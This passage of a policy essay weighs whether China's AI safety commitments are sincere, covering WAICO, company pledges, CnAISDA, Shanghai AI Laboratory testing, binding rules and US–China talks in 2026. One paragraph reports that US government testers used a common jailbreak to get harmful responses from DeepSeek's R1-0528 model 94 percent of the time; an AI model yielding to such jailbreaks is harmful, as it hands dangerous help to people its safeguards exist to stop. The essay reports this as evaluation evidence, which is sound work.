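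The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Graylin reports that most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building their own AI capacity. This supports one part of the sovereignty critique, because a process that only governments control would probably have different priorities. It also helps explain why China's offer of training and technology appeals to so many governments.

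### WAICO: rival rule-maker or training scheme?

Ten days after the Geneva meeting began, 29 states signed the agreement that founded WAICO. The reported members include Russia, Belarus, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Indonesia, Brazil and Serbia. No major Western democracy joined. The Chinese state agency Xinhua reports in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that the agreement commits WAICO to making AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua also quotes Guterres calling it a "natural development" of the Initiative.

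Its functions are still vague. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, wrote in August that little was known about its funding or projects. Chinese officials describe its work as development, joint innovation, narrowing the AI gap between countries, and cooperation on rules and standards. The firmest promises at the launch came from the Chinese government, which pledged the 5,000 training places and, as Human Rights in China (2026) also reports, closer cooperation with ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union and BRICS.

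Caster sees WAICO as a rival to rights-based governance even if it replaces no existing body, because organizations that train officials, set standards and bring governments together gradually shape what counts as good practice. Members can then promote Chinese approaches in more influential forums. Caster finds Serbia's membership especially worrying because it gives WAICO early legitimacy in Europe, but concedes that China's bid for leadership is so far "more aspirational than impactful".

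In CEIAS's collection, Blablová thinks it may be a mistake to start from rule-making, and describes WAICO as mostly a container for things China already does with individual countries. On this view, WAICO helps Beijing gain partners, supporters at the UN and customers for Chinese AI, and any norms would spread more through the technology than through documents.

Both expect influence to come from practical cooperation, and they differ mainly on whether shaping the rules is the purpose or a by-product. Graylin takes a position between them, arguing that those who see WAICO as a rival institution are right about China's intent, but that its actual agenda closely matches a fund for skills, data and computing power that Guterres has proposed. Graylin therefore wants Western governments to seek observer status and help write testing standards, and argues that a boycott would leave the training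 of developing countries to Beijing.

Graylin's advice seems better than staying away, although observers have no vote and could lend respectability to rules they dislike. The training and cooperation centers that Xi promised at the launch match Blablová's description of a channel for Chinese technology. They also make Caster's fear more plausible, because a government that relies on China for its AI has a reason to support Beijing's positions elsewhere.

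## Are its safety commitments sincere?

Parts of the Chinese government probably do worry about the dangers of powerful AI, but Beijing has given up little so far to reduce them. Its clearest statements about human control of AI require no sacrifice, and its burdensome rules mostly serve other purposes, above all controlling content.

A government's sincerity is hard to judge because its officials do not all think alike. A workable test is whether China would act to keep AI safe if no foreigners were watching and it had to give something up to do so. A country that tests its models because it fears them would pass, even though it is acting out of self-interest. Sheehan expects both China and the United States to act on AI risks because they consider it essential to their own security.

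"Human control" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a person approves the use of a weapon, that people can stop an AI system that acts against their wishes, or that the Communist Party keeps control of the technology. China could be sincere about one of these and indifferent to another.

Evidence of sincerity is stronger the more it costs Beijing. From cheapest to most expensive:

1. **Statements** cost almost nothing.
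2. **Voluntary pledges** cost companies some embarrassment if they break them.
3. **Institutions** take money, staff and political effort.
4. **Binding rules** slow companies down.
5. **Enforcement** means delaying or punishing companies that the government wants to succeed.
6. **Restraint in development**, such as holding back a dangerous model, means losing ground to the United States.

On frontier AI risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable systems, China has many statements to its name and almost no restraint.

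### From a ministry committee to the Party plenum

Chinese leaders had said for years that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but Sheehan thought in 2024 that they had mainly meant national security and the state's control of AI. The call to "ensure that AI is always under human control" came after that slogan, in one of six ethical norms that an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued in September 2021. The norms were soft law from a single ministry, so they revealed little about what the top leadership thought.

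The Initiative's wording on human control is older than the alarm over chatbots. Two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese diplomats used nearly the same words in a position paper for a meeting about weapons, where human control usually means that a person decides whether to attack. The Initiative, with Xi's backing, later used the phrase in its passage on testing and risk levels. The drafters therefore did not invent it to please the hosts of the British summit, held two weeks after the Initiative's release.

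China sent a vice minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, to the Bletchley Park summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks along with 28 other parties, including the United States and the EU. Sheehan did not think the signature could settle whether China was worried about losing control of AI. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Chinese officials had repeatedly said they feared exclusion from international rule-making, so China could have signed only to avoid being left out.

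The Party's Third Plenum in July 2024 is better evidence because the leadership uses these meetings to set domestic policy and has less reason to impress foreigners. Its decision called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, is ambiguous, so Sheehan looked at the context. The call appeared in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section covered AI-generated content. The leaders were evidently thinking of large-scale threats to the public rather than censorship.

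Later official commentary was less clear. One explainer listed jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations" as the risks, while an op-ed in the *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology". Sheehan concluded that the leadership planned to do something about large-scale dangers but had not made clear which ones.

MIRI's list has more statements of this kind, some blunter than the Initiative. Three months before Xi announced it, Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. Several senior officials have talked this way over three years, so their message is unlikely to be a whim. But they were nearly always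 speaking to foreigners, and calls for cooperation also make China look responsible.

### Company pledges

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international set of pledges. Signatories promised, among other things, to publish how they would handle severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary written after the 2025 Shanghai conference, reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Compliance in other countries was also patchy.

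In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic safety commitments that closely followed the Seoul text. Companies renewed these pledges in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek did not take part, but its absence alone proves little because it may have had reasons unrelated to safety.

DeepSeek's models are a better reason for concern. US government testers used a common jailbreaking method to get around the safeguards on DeepSeek's R1-0528 model. They got harmful responses 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American models. The US government is not a neutral judge of a Chinese rival, but the gap is very large.

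China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that 10 of the 17 companies also contributed to the standards for testing chatbots on political content, and treats those standards as a fair guide to what China mainly means by AI safety. This is good evidence about the government's priorities but weak evidence about the companies' priorities, because any company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to meet the content rules and so has a reason to help write the tests, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risks.

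### Safety institutions without much power

In August 2024 Sheehan suggested watching whether China would create a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. China created one six months later, at least on paper, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched alongside the Paris AI summit. MIRI dates CnAISDA to June 2025, perhaps because Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) published a paper about it that month.

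Its leaders are influential in China. They include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

But AI Frontiers found that the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. It is a coalition of existing institutions with its address at Tsinghua University, and its main job is to represent China in discussions abroad. The lack of a Chinese-language website suggests that the association is not meant to supervise Chinese labs.

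The testing work is more substantial. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier AI risks, along with an analysis of the risks from Chinese and foreign models. Chinese researchers had previously done little work on dangers such as AI systems deceiving people or helping them develop biological and chemical weapons. The laboratory used testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that its work had come close to British and American evaluations.

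Triolo considers the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, but sees little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models before release. Its findings do not automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

### A framework for domestic readers

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the document most directly linked to the Initiative. Two bodies under China's internet regulator published version 2.0 in September 2025 and wrote in it that they had created the first version to implement the Initiative.

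The new version covers nearly thirty risks, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. It warns that terrorists could learn from AI systems how to make weapons of mass destruction, and proposes keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. To guard against loss of control, it says humans should make the final decisions, and suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The new version is far more specific than the Initiative's single sentence, but companies are not required to follow it.

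Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for Chinese readers. Officials released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, a week before the UN General Assembly, where China instead presented a vague plan for spreading AI. The first version had also led to Chinese technical standards, some already in force. If they are right, the framework is better evidence of real concern than a speech at the UN, because it was not aimed mainly at foreigners. They still judged that China gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

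Sheehan was no more certain in May 2026. In ChinaTalk's podcast episode *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he recalled asking people involved in the framework what its new passages on safety meant. They replied that the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. China had since created a working group on AI safety standards under Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Sheehan also said that Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, had shaken some people in the Chinese bureaucracy, while others thought they had the problem under control.

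### Binding rules for other risks

China has more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI, according to Sheehan's *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026). The early ones protected censorship. Regulators have since required labels on AI-generated content and addressed psychological harm to users, and they are beginning to deal with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. But none of the rules Sheehan describes requires a lab to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon or evade human control.

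Because of the content rules, which took effect in 2023, some companies waited several months for permission to release a model, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Beijing is clearly willing to hold its companies back when it cares enough about a risk, so its lack of similar rules for frontier risks suggests it cares less about them.

That comparison is a little harsh on China. Its censors have had decades of practice, while tests for loss of control are immature everywhere. The United States does not require such tests either. The order Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary programme for testing powerful models before release.

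The content rules may even lead Chinese labs to do less testing of other kinds. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese labs' tests for frontier risks were "nowhere near the level" of those in American labs. Chinese labs have heavy compliance duties, so they do little voluntary testing. American labs have had few legal duties and have put more effort into voluntary tests.

There is even less evidence of restraint. Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and there seems to be no public case of Beijing delaying a model because people might lose control of it. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House China official, said in the same ChinaTalk conversation that Chinese regulators had stopped labs from buying Nvidia chips. This holds the labs back, but the regulators acted because they feared American leverage. The draft export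 limits of October 2026 invoke human control, but they restrict what companies may transfer abroad, not what they may build.

### Concordia AI's numbers

Concordia AI has tracked Chinese safety work since October 2023 in its *State of AI Safety in China* reports. They cover research, policy, diplomacy, company practice and expert opinion, and one of their main measures is the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. The 2025 edition found that the number of papers had more than doubled in a year. According to a column in Jewish World Review, the 2026 edition found that monthly output rose by roughly another 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026.

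The fast growth in Chinese AI safety papers measures researchers' interest rather than the government's. In 2024 Sheehan found that most of the technical safety work came from universities and relatively little from the leading AI companies, unlike in the United States. A count of papers also cannot show whether any lab uses the results. Safety's share of all Chinese AI research would be more informative than the total, since a growing field produces more papers on every topic.

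Concordia AI wrote the 2025 risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, so its reports on Chinese AI safety partly cover its own work and its partner's. It has an interest in making that work look substantial, and as an organization in Beijing it has reason to be careful about criticizing the government.

Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, nevertheless carries a good deal of news unflattering to China. One issue reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same think tank had found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. An earlier issue noted that new Chinese guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly. An organization that only wanted to promote China would probably have left these things out, so the newsletter's facts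 seem reliable enough to use. The larger risk is that readers will assume an increase in papers means an increase in government action.

### Two views of the same conference

Graylin and Triolo both went to the Shanghai conference in July 2026 and came back with opposite impressions. Triolo thought the discussion of safety had changed greatly since the previous year, and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Triolo thinks China no longer doubts that it needs institutions for frontier safety and is now working out how to divide the work among them.

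Graylin's contacts near the regulators equated safety with control of information. Graylin also found that the labs gave little priority to weapons risks and almost none to loss of control. Graylin therefore expects proposals about loss of control to fail in China, but sees better prospects for cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons.

Much of the difference between Triolo and Graylin comes from the people they listened to. Triolo writes mostly about research institutes, standards bodies and safety specialists, and spoke on a panel about international cooperation. Graylin relies on lab leaders and contacts near the regulators. Triolo also compares China's expertise with what it had a year earlier, while Graylin asks what the people in charge care about now.

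Triolo and Graylin disagree less about the facts. Triolo accepts that Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills of a national evaluator but not the authority, and Graylin accepts that some safety institutes are paying more attention to loss of control. China seems to have a growing number of capable people who take these risks seriously, and regulators who have not given them much power.

Graylin's evidence matters more for judging whether the state is sincere today, because regulators and labs decide which models the public gets. Triolo's may be the better guide to future policy. Scientists were the first in China to raise these risks, and, as Sheehan pointed out in 2024, senior scientists often have more say in policy there than in the United States.

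Graylin also found one encouraging sign. Several Chinese contacts supported, without prompting, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. If such a standard ever applied to Chinese labs, it would commit Beijing to much more than a speech does.

### What the talks with Washington produced

The US–China talks of September 2026 produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a plan for further talks, but no limits on AI development. The United States took most of the initiative. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), US officials proposed the alerts to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20 and kept chip controls out of the discussion. Sheehan had advised against offering chips in exchange for work on safety, arguing that a government that does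 such work only as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

Gewirtz recalled in ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the Biden administration a "cold shoulder" on AI safety, then realized that talks had little downside. In November 2024 Xi agreed with Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

At the end of the Washington summit, the US and Chinese governments announced, in nearly the same words, an incident channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits that would continue in November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The main difference between their statements is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The summit produced "no major breakthroughs", according to Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

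Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised expectations for the next meeting, in Shenzhen, by saying the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

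The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers human control over military action but not the danger that a civilian system escapes its operators. By early December neither government seems to have reported a separate session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods.

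China gave up little in these talks, so they are weak evidence of whether it is sincere. The incident channel could eventually provide better evidence, because Beijing would lose secrecy and prestige by reporting an accident at one of its own labs. In May, four months before the two sides agreed to set up the channel, Sheehan had "very low expectations" that either country would call the other as soon as something went wrong.
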